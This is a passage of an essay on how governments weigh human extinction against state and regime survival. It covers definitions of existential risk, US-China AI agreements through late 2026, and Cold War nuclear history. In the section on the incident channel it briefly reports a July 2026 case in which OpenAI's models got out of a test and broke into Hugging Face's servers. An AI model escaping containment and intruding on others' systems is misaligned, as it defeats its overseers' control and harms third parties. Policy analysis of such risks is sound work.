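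IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* criticizes the wider definition on the grounds that Bostrom's use of "terminal" is idiosyncratic, since people could survive some of the events he applies it to. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that do not obviously concern the existence of anything, but she thinks researchers need the broader concept whatever they call it. She starts from the idea that an event counts if it is at least nearly as bad as premature human extinction. Her example is an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world and leaves most future people with very poor lives. She adds that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to count such a takeover as a catastrophe.

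However, a definition based on how bad an outcome is would be awkward for diplomats. A Chinese official would not call permanent Communist Party rule a catastrophe, and an American might not call permanent American dominance one. But governments can agree on what extinction is without agreeing on what makes a good society.

Nobody can be sure in advance that a tyranny will be permanent. Greaves points out that an observer who saw a regime take over the world could not rule out that it would collapse a few years later. So far, totalitarian regimes have tended to soften or fall. In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was luck.

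In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. Each new leader may lose faith in the system, as Nikita Khrushchev partly did after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. A regime could try to shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but then it would fall behind freer rivals. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would remove those rivals.

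Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely, in which case no human successor could change course. They add that outsiders could still stop leaders who controlled only one country, unless treaties of non-interference were also permanent. An AI agreement in which the great powers promised to leave one another's political systems alone could therefore remove one of the last ways of ending a tyranny.

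In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance to a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He called this a guess, and he made it long before today's AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem below the organisation's top priorities because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer promising ways to work on it. The profile also describes serious obstacles for such a regime, which would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. AI could help with all of these tasks, but it would have to help a great deal.

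### What a pact against extinction leaves out

The table compares how three outcomes are judged under a pact that covers only extinction, under Bostrom and Ord's wider definitions, and by the regime itself.

| Outcome | Pact against extinction alone | Bostrom and Ord | The regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | The outcome it exists to prevent | Existential catastrophe | End of the regime |
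| The regime rules the world permanently and oppressively | Not covered | Existential catastrophe | Survival |
| The regime falls and its people live on | Not covered | Usually not a catastrophe | End of the regime |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pact reduces the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% by letting only a few governments build the strongest AI, but the concentration of power raises the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The pact succeeds if it is judged only by extinction risk. Bostrom and Ord also count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so by their standard the total risk rises from 3% to 4%. A government that expected to be the tyrant would see both the lower risk of extinction and the higher chance of tyranny as improvements.

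Caplan argued that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism as a separate research question, to answer after the most dangerous period has passed. It also asks how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and gives surveillance with AI as an example. A regime that already watched its citizens closely would find it easy to accept such surveillance for humanity's sake.

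Public warnings also often focus on extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 and signed by many leading researchers and executives. The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention tyranny. This omission probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign.

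Negotiators could make the same choice for the same reason. If they insisted on a clause against tyranny, the governments it was aimed at might leave the talks, and the world would lose the protection against extinction as well. A more practical clause might forbid any one person from commanding an AI force large enough to stage a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for democracies. It would not require anyone to define tyranny or prove that a regime was permanent. But foreign inspectors would have to examine who gives orders to a country's army and police, and a ruler who relied on AI forces to stay in power would have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out.

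## What the United States and China have agreed to limit

By early December 2026 the United States and China had publicly agreed on one clear limit on AI. In November 2024 both governments said that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official has since reported a second limit, on major military operations, but China's official account of the same meeting leaves it out. In their other joint announcements about AI, the two governments agreed only to talk.

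### Bletchley and Geneva

The United States and China first endorsed the same international statement on AI catastrophe on 1 November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or failed to keep them in line with human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation.

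They promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and keep meeting. No government agreed to give up any AI capability or use, so there were no limits to verify. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies to work on testing models before release.

The signatories endorsed the same text, but their officials stressed different dangers. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London that day, said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity. She then asked whether a flood of AI-made falsehoods was not also "existential for democracy". This was a kind of concern for regime survival, though the regime was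 a system of government in which her own party could lose power.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. That year each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly. Neither resolution was binding, and both left out military uses.

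### The nuclear pledge of 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's official account made both points in nearly the same words. Only the first is a limit, because neither government specified what prudent and responsible development would rule out.

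The Lima pledge by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover an AI system that studies radar and satellite data and warns a president of incoming missiles. A leader who launched because of a false alarm from such a system would still have kept the Lima pledge.

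The United States gave up nothing by making the pledge, because its policy already went further. China publishes little about how it commands its nuclear forces, but the Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute leadership of the army, so it is unlikely to want software to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In practice, human control of those weapons means control by a country's leaders, so the pledge protects humanity and the state without reducing the leaders' power. It might disadvantage a government that feared a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, because automatic retaliation would help deter such an attack.

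Neither country can verify that the other is keeping the pledge. Inspectors would need access to nuclear command systems, which are among the most closely guarded things either country has, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. The pledge therefore depends on each leader's wish to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the same meeting Xi named four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. "Path and system" refers to Communist Party rule. That red line helps explain why the AI agreements published since then don't mention surveillance or censorship, but it doesn't make the nuclear pledge insincere.

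### The summits in Beijing and Washington

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris that China did sign. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and promises more confidence for businesses and consumers. There was talk of AI guardrails around the visit, but when Xi looked back on it in September, he mentioned the agreement on strategic stability and no limit on AI.

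The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who described it as part of the countries' economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The table compares what each government reported about AI. The American wording comes from the White House's September fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

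| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on the substance, and neither contains a limit, but they use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Chinese official media have kept to "AI". When Bessent gave a speech in November about the dialogue on superintelligence, Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive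 relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) described it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be only a matter of taste for now, but it would matter if the two governments ever tried to ban superintelligence, because American officials use the word for chatbots that are already on sale.

Chinese officials also reported a broader understanding. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed on 24 September that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and said that AI must stay under human control. Three days later, The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that both leaders had agreed to jointly prevent misuse. Wang was probably overstating what Trump had accepted, because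 this commitment is not among the eight outcomes China itself listed.

Officials were more precise about other subjects. The Chinese list gives a figure of $30 billion for tariff cuts and specifies two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) adds that China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. It also reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

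### Reporting an AI accident to a rival

The incident channel is the most practical result of the Washington summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months after the summit, it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers would be a good trial case. It had no obvious connection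 with China, but a Chinese official would want to know whether the same models could reach Chinese servers.

A government has some selfish reasons to report an escaped model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning does the government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and lowers the chance of serious damage from 3% to 1%. If that damage would do 1,000 units of harm to the government's own country, the warning prevents an expected 20 units of harm there, so the government gives it. If the damage would do 300 units of harm to each of the two countries, the warning prevents only 6 units in the government's own country, so the government stays silent, even though the warning would prevent 12 units across both. Self-interest may therefore be enough to get the worst accidents reported, but not the smaller ones, from which engineers could learn how to prevent a catastrophe.

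A duty to report would help with the smaller accidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two governments settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to comply. It also proposed that they define "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control. These rules would bind both Chinese and American companies and would limit secrecy. But the account does not speak for the Chinese government, and neither government has publicly adopted the proposal.

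A channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Either country can make a test call to find out whether the AI channel works, but neither can find out this way whether the other would report an accident it could hide.

### Shenzhen and the missing November dialogue

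Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that nine days earlier Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". This would be some progress, because China was outside the group that agreed in 2023 to work on such tests. But governments can compare their tests without agreeing that a model which fails one must stay off the market. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

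Accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails, without listing any, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but not about how to define it. It is a finance site's news summary, not an official text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, though it reports a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

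The military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on the business channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

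Taken literally, the first version would be a large concession. American warships carry guns that can track and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule covering every military decision would forbid this, and neither navy seems likely to accept it. The other two versions would require governments to give up almost nothing, since none plans to let software start a war. They would still allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima pledge, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

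Nobody outside the armed forces could easily check even the weakest version. An autonomous drone looks much the same as a remotely piloted one, and a government could add or remove the requirement for human approval with a software update. A week after Bessent's interview, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation. Beijing may well agree, since in 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though they defined these so narrowly that few weapons would qualify.

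On the day of the meeting Trump also rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi sounds much more cautious, and his government's official publications have warned of a danger to human survival. Yet in his published remarks at the Washington and Shenzhen summits he did not offer to restrict the training of Chinese models, even on condition that the United States did the same. He would have risked little by making such an offer if he was sure that Trump would refuse, and it would have embarrassed Trump in front of the many Americans who want AI to slow down. Perhaps Xi did not want to spoil a friendly summit. He may also have worried that Trump, or a later president, would accept.

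It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for Caixin, proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Its photo caption still described the next round as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session before the month ended. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. If so, it fell short of the detailed work on definitions and reporting expected in the Chinese commentary. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

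### Eight subjects compared

In the table, "agreed" means both governments have confirmed a commitment in their official accounts. "Discussed" means officials have raised the subject with each other, or named it as a shared concern, without committing to limit it. "Absent" means the subject does not appear in the joint statements and summit accounts described above.

| Subject | Status | What exists |
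|---|---|---|
| Military launch decisions | Agreed for nuclear weapons; reported only by the United States for other major operations | A limit on who decides, with no means of checking |
| AI incidents | Agreed, but only to communicate | A channel with no published rules on what to report |
| Cyberattack | Discussed | Named at Bletchley; some attacks might count as incidents |
| Biological misuse | Discussed | Biotechnology named at Bletchley; no limit since |
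| Training of more capable models | Absent | American hopes of comparing tests before release |
| Open weights (models that anyone can download and modify) | Absent | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Absent | Nothing |
| Political content | Discussed | Disinformation named at Bletchley; no limit since |

If governments mainly want to protect their own states and regimes, limits should appear first where a danger threatens humanity, the state and the regime alike, and where governments give up little by complying. The nuclear pledge fits this prediction well. An AI that started a nuclear war could destroy all three, and neither leader wanted to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. The lack of any limit on training also fits. A model that escaped human control could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, but governments would give up a lot by limiting training, and whoever cheated would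 gain an advantage.

By September 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times and had announced nothing about AI and biology. Biological misuse should have been one of the easiest subjects to agree on, because hardly anyone in power wants a terrorist to have an engineered virus. Trump had even told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of AI.

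One possible reason is that a limit would require greater sacrifices than it seems to. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids governments to make such weapons, so a new agreement would mostly have to restrict what information AI companies let their models provide. That is difficult for the open models that Chinese companies favour, because users can remove the safeguards. A serious rule against biological misuse might therefore force China to give up an important part of its AI industry. This explanation is plausible, but it revises the estimate of the sacrifices after the prediction has failed, and almost any failed prediction could be defended that way.

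The two governments may have promised only what they were already doing, a simpler explanation that fits the record at least as well. Both already kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither was about to let AI launch a major military operation by itself. If so, the pledges are very weak evidence of whose survival either government had in mind, since even a government that cared only about trade could have made them.

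Regime survival would matter most in negotiations over surveillance and political content, but there are no reports that the United States asked China to limit AI surveillance and that China refused. The lack of an agreement is therefore weaker evidence of China's position than a refusal would be. The October commentary mentioned that deepfakes could damage social trust, so Chinese negotiators may eventually ask for international rules on fabricated content. The United States might then have to decide whether such rules would protect voters from fraud or help the Communist Party silence its critics.

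### Verification, business, mistrust and time

Difficulties with verification explain some of the gaps. Neither country could easily tell what the other was training inside a data centre, so a government that stopped might fall behind one that only pretended to. Neither can check the nuclear pledge either, but they made it anyway. Difficulties with verification seem to prevent a promise only when keeping it would put a government at a disadvantage if the other side cheated. If China secretly put software in charge of its missiles, the United States would be in danger, but it would not have weakened itself by keeping humans in charge of its own.

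Commercial interest probably matters more. The AI dialogue began inside trade talks, and officials who spent the same week bargaining over tariffs were unlikely to propose a rule that would cost their companies billions. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests national advantage was a motive as well as business. Neither motive explains why no reporting rules have been published for the incident channel, since such rules would cost companies relatively little.

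Mistrust between the two governments is easier to document. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington had tightened its chip controls that same week. Three days before the summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) quotes spokesperson Mao Ning replying that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups. Each government therefore had recent reason to suspect that the other wanted to weaken it, which supports the view that fear of a rival state, more than fear of their own citizens, has kept them from limiting the most capable models.

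The negotiators were also short of time. A Chinese source close to the talks told 玉渊谭天 that the September schedule had been very tight and that the two countries had left specific problems for November. Two months is a short time to define a severe loss of control, because researchers disagree about what the phrase means. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, also told 玉渊谭天 that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that his state could go first. But the two governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier and held their first talks in Geneva in May 2024. They had enough time to settle simple matters, such as who answers the phone, so the delay is at least partly a matter of priorities.

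## Nuclear war and the willingness to risk everyone for a cause

Governments first signed a joint statement about catastrophic AI in 2023, and none has yet had to choose in a crisis between its own power and everyone's safety. Nuclear rivals have faced that choice since the early 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs. Historians can read some of the leaders' private messages to each other, which are better evidence of what they believed than speeches.

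The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear war might have left many people alive, and some leaders who discussed the end of mankind did not literally expect it. The division into species, state and regime also leaves out a motive found in the nuclear record. Some people thought a cause, such as world socialism or human freedom, mattered more than any government and perhaps more than most people's lives.

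In the Soviet Union, belief in communism made it risky to admit that nuclear war endangered everyone. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Party doctrine held that only capitalism would perish, so his colleagues made him retract the remark. They also used it against him when they removed him as prime minister the following February. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the attack, later said much the same thing.

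### Mao and half of mankind

On 18 November 1957 Mao Zedong told Communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and probably more. He said it "would not be that bad" if half died, and predicted that the other half would live under socialism and the population would recover within a century (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). He said he had argued about this with India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who was more pessimistic.

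Mao softened the passage when he edited the speech. In the edited version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives of Sixty-four Communist and Workers' Parties* (Mao, 1957), half of mankind dies only "if the worst came to the worst", Nehru is an unnamed foreign statesman, China desires peace, and the words "not that bad" are gone. In both versions, the imperialists start the war and socialism wins it. The unedited version is also imperfect, because it is an English translation of a Russian record of what Mao's interpreter said.

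Neither version shows that Mao would have sacrificed the species. In the edited text, the foreign statesman expects a nuclear war to kill everyone, while Mao expects more than a billion survivors. We can't tell what Mao would have said if he had also expected everyone to die. He also led more than 600 million people, so he could expect many of the survivors to be Chinese. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný was appalled, because his country had only 12 million people and would lose them all.

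Mao had good reason to bluff. He admitted in the speech that China had only hand grenades, and during the Korean War and again in 1955, American officials had hinted at nuclear attacks on China. A government that cannot retaliate may be safer if its enemies think it is unafraid. Mao also said the Communist countries needed fifteen years of peace, and in the edited text he advised them to despise their enemies in strategy but take them seriously in tactics.

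Mao acted cautiously. He started a nuclear weapons programme in 1955, which makes little sense if he thought the bomb unimportant. When he shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships. He probably believed that China could outlast a nuclear war, but he worked to avoid one.

### Russell and Hook on surrender

Western intellectuals soon argued about whether freedom was worth the same risk. *Time* reported in February 1958 that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell expected nuclear disarmament to lead to Communist domination. Christianity Today (1958), an American evangelical magazine hostile to his position, quoted the report's next point, that "domination is preferable to the prospect of nuclear war".

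Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this view in *The New Leader* on 7 April. The magazine sent Russell the article three days later (Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733*, 2004), and the two men argued in its pages until July.

Russell wanted both sides to disarm by agreement. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought the West should disarm anyway, even if this led to Communist rule of the world. He disliked Communism, but he thought mankind could outlive it, as it had outlived many tyrannies, whereas it could not recover from extinction. In his *Preface* to *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, published the next year, he called opinions about the merits of East and West "not relevant" to the dangers of nuclear war.

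In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, Russell had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. When critics later accused him of inconsistency, he compared himself to a passenger who gets off a train because it has broken down. His goal had not changed, but the old threat had become suicidal.

Hook gave a practical argument and a moral one. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to fight one, and that an offer to surrender would only make Moscow more stubborn. Hook (1962) also warned that surrender might not bring safety, because the Communist powers could turn on one another and leave the West "both Red and Dead". He called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only choices, since the West was living with neither. *Civil Defense* makes a similar point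 against the American diplomat George Kennan, who had said it was better to be Red than dead.

Hook's moral argument went further than anything Mao said in Moscow, because it did not depend on anyone surviving. Mao could accept a nuclear war because he expected half of mankind to survive it. Hook wrote that those who would live at any cost "have already written for themselves an epitaph of infamy". Some of his opponents held that right and wrong would mean nothing if nobody survived. He replied that people who had died resisting great evils had never needed a guarantee of survivors.

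An example with invented numbers shows where the two philosophers disagreed. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill everyone, that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, and that a year under Communist rule is worth half as much as a free one.

- If Communist rule would last 200 years, surrender costs the equivalent of 100 free years out of 10,000. Resistance is worthwhile only if it brings less than a 1% chance of war.
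- If Communist rule would be permanent, surrender costs the equivalent of 5,000 free years, and resistance is worthwhile at any chance of war below 50%.
- If Communist rule would last 200 years but the Communist powers had a 5% chance of soon destroying the world themselves, the threshold is about 6%.

Much therefore depends on how long the tyranny would last. The Soviet regime fell after 74 years, which slightly supports Russell's position. But it fell while competing with richer and freer countries, and Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government would have no such rivals.

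Hook was right that Communist powers might fight one another. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The West also kept its weapons and its freedom without a nuclear war, as Hook predicted. This is weaker evidence for his position than it looks, because nobody would be alive to judge the gamble if it had ended in human extinction.

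Hook's position was partly a bargaining strategy, since he expected that being ready to fight a war would prevent one. The strategy works only if Soviet leaders want to live and believe that the West would fight. It offers no protection against a false alarm, and it becomes very dangerous if both sides adopt it.

### October 1962

In the early hours of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro went to the Soviet ambassador's home in Havana and spent about five hours writing a letter to Khrushchev. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated 26 October, he said that he expected an American attack within 72 hours, most probably an air raid. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba instead, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said an invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

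Later accounts often omit the condition, as does the title of Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022). Khrushchev omitted it too. In his reply of 30 October (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962, *Cuban Missile Crisis*), he wrote that Castro had proposed a first strike and that this would start a thermonuclear world war.

Castro protested the next day that he had meant a strike only if the United States attacked Cuba and Soviet people were dying alongside the Cubans, according to Alekseev (1962), *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*. The ambassador gave a fuller account two days later in Alekseev (1962), *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*. While Castro was dictating, Alekseev had asked him whether he wanted a first strike. Castro answered that he did not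 want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union should get ahead of them and "erase them from the face of the earth". He was therefore recommending that the Soviet Union use nuclear weapons first, but only after an attack on Cuba.

This advice is hard to explain as an attempt to protect either the nation or the regime. A Soviet strike could not have saved Castro's government from an invasion, and American retaliation would probably have destroyed the island. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Castro said he had taken it for granted that an invasion would become a nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear. If he was right, a first strike would have done Cuba no further harm and might have spared some Soviet cities.

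Castro seems to have meant what he wrote. He sent the letter privately to an ally, so it could not frighten Washington, and he put the chance of an American attack at 95%. He may also have wanted to stiffen Khrushchev's resolve. In 2010 he told the American journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, given what he now knew, it had not been worth it.

Khrushchev shared Castro's cause, but told him that Communists struggled against imperialism "not in order to die" but to win later. He withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. His colleagues held the humiliation against him when they removed him from power two years later. He had put avoiding war ahead of his own standing, but a war would have destroyed his country as well as much of humanity, so his retreat doesn't show whether he cared more about his country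 or about humanity.

President Kennedy also took risks with everybody's lives, and some of his reasons were political. On the first day of the crisis his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the missiles were a domestic political problem, not a military one. Kennedy blockaded Cuba, and later put the odds of war between one in three and even. Other advisers feared that weakness over Cuba would invite a Soviet move against West Berlin, so he wasn't thinking only of votes. But he kept the promise about Turkey secret, which spared him a quarrel with his allies and protected him from critics just before the congressional elections.

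Those who spoke most freely about sacrifice could not have started a nuclear war. Mao had no bomb in 1957, Castro did not control the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Hook held no office. Khrushchev and Kennedy could have started one, and both made concessions to avoid it.

### The bomb and the class struggle

Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles to Cuba and of surrender for removing them. The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party replied with an open letter in *Pravda* on 14 July 1963. In the English version that Beijing published, the committee wrote that "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions" (CPSU Central Committee, 1963). In other translations, the bomb does not observe the class principle.

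Marxists had reason to take the argument seriously, because most people in capitalist countries are workers, and a nuclear war would kill millions of them for every monopolist it killed. The Central Committee asked who would build the "beautiful future" if exploiters and exploited lay under the same ruins, and whether the Chinese had consulted the workers who would die. One could ask Hook the same question, since a war for Western freedom would also have killed people in countries that had taken no side.

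The Central Committee unfairly treated a passage in a 1960 Chinese collection, *Long Live Leninism!*, as a plan to start a war. In it, the Chinese promised a civilisation "a thousand times higher" on the ruins of imperialism, but they were writing about a war that the imperialists forced on everyone else.

The letter was also useful in diplomacy. Talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban opened in Moscow the next day, and Soviet leaders had to explain to other Communists why they were bargaining with capitalists. Their willingness to put humanity above their own state had limits, because they promised in the same letter to use nuclear weapons if attacked, and they also argued that peace strengthened socialism. But Khrushchev had told Castro much the same about nuclear war in private less than nine months earlier, which suggests that the fear was sincere.

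### Putin and a world without Russia

A promise to retaliate is a threat to kill a great many people for a cause that may already be lost. Vladimir Putin put this bluntly in a documentary in March 2018 when he asked, "Why would we want a world where there's no Russia?" (translated in Meduza's *Contrary to public opinion, President Putin is not in favor of nuclear annihilation*, 2018). He was explaining that Russia would launch its missiles only after its warning system had detected an attack.

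That October, in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018), an interviewer asked Putin about the remark. He complained that people were quoting him out of context and said Russian doctrine did not allow a pre-emptive strike. He agreed that retaliation would mean a global catastrophe, then said Russians would go to paradise "as martyrs" while the aggressors would simply perish.

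A few days before the documentary appeared, Putin had said that Russia might also use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine that lowered the threshold further, to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

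These statements express concern for the state, but Russian officials don't always separate it from its ruler. In 2014 Vyacheslav Volodin, then a senior Kremlin official, said that without Putin there was no Russia. If Putin agreed, he might treat a threat to his rule as a threat to the state's existence. Russell had a similar worry in 1957, when he asked whether anyone doubted that Hitler would have dragged all mankind into his own ruin if he could.

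Putin's question makes most sense as bargaining, because retaliation cannot save Russia once an enemy has launched its missiles. The threat is useful only if it prevents an attack. Other nuclear powers rely on the same logic. Each British prime minister writes sealed orders telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and most have never revealed what they wrote.

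### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final answer to Kennedy read over the radio. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". It required little of either government and helped both avoid an accidental war, so each had reason to support it whether it cared about the survival of its regime, its state or the human species.

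The test ban required greater concessions. In a July letter to Kennedy, relayed in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Khrushchev welcomed a draft treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. Fallout from the tests had been reaching people everywhere, including through children's milk, so the treaty also helped people in countries that had no nuclear weapons.

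But the three governments could still test underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. They had failed to agree on a complete ban partly because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered no more than three. They could detect tests above ground from a distance, without inspections. Each government also kept the right to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered the "supreme interests" of its country. They probably did want to protect humanity from fallout, but they did so only as far as their military plans and secrecy allowed.

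The treaty also hindered new nuclear powers, which had the greatest need for above-ground tests. Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would accept action against China's bomb programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

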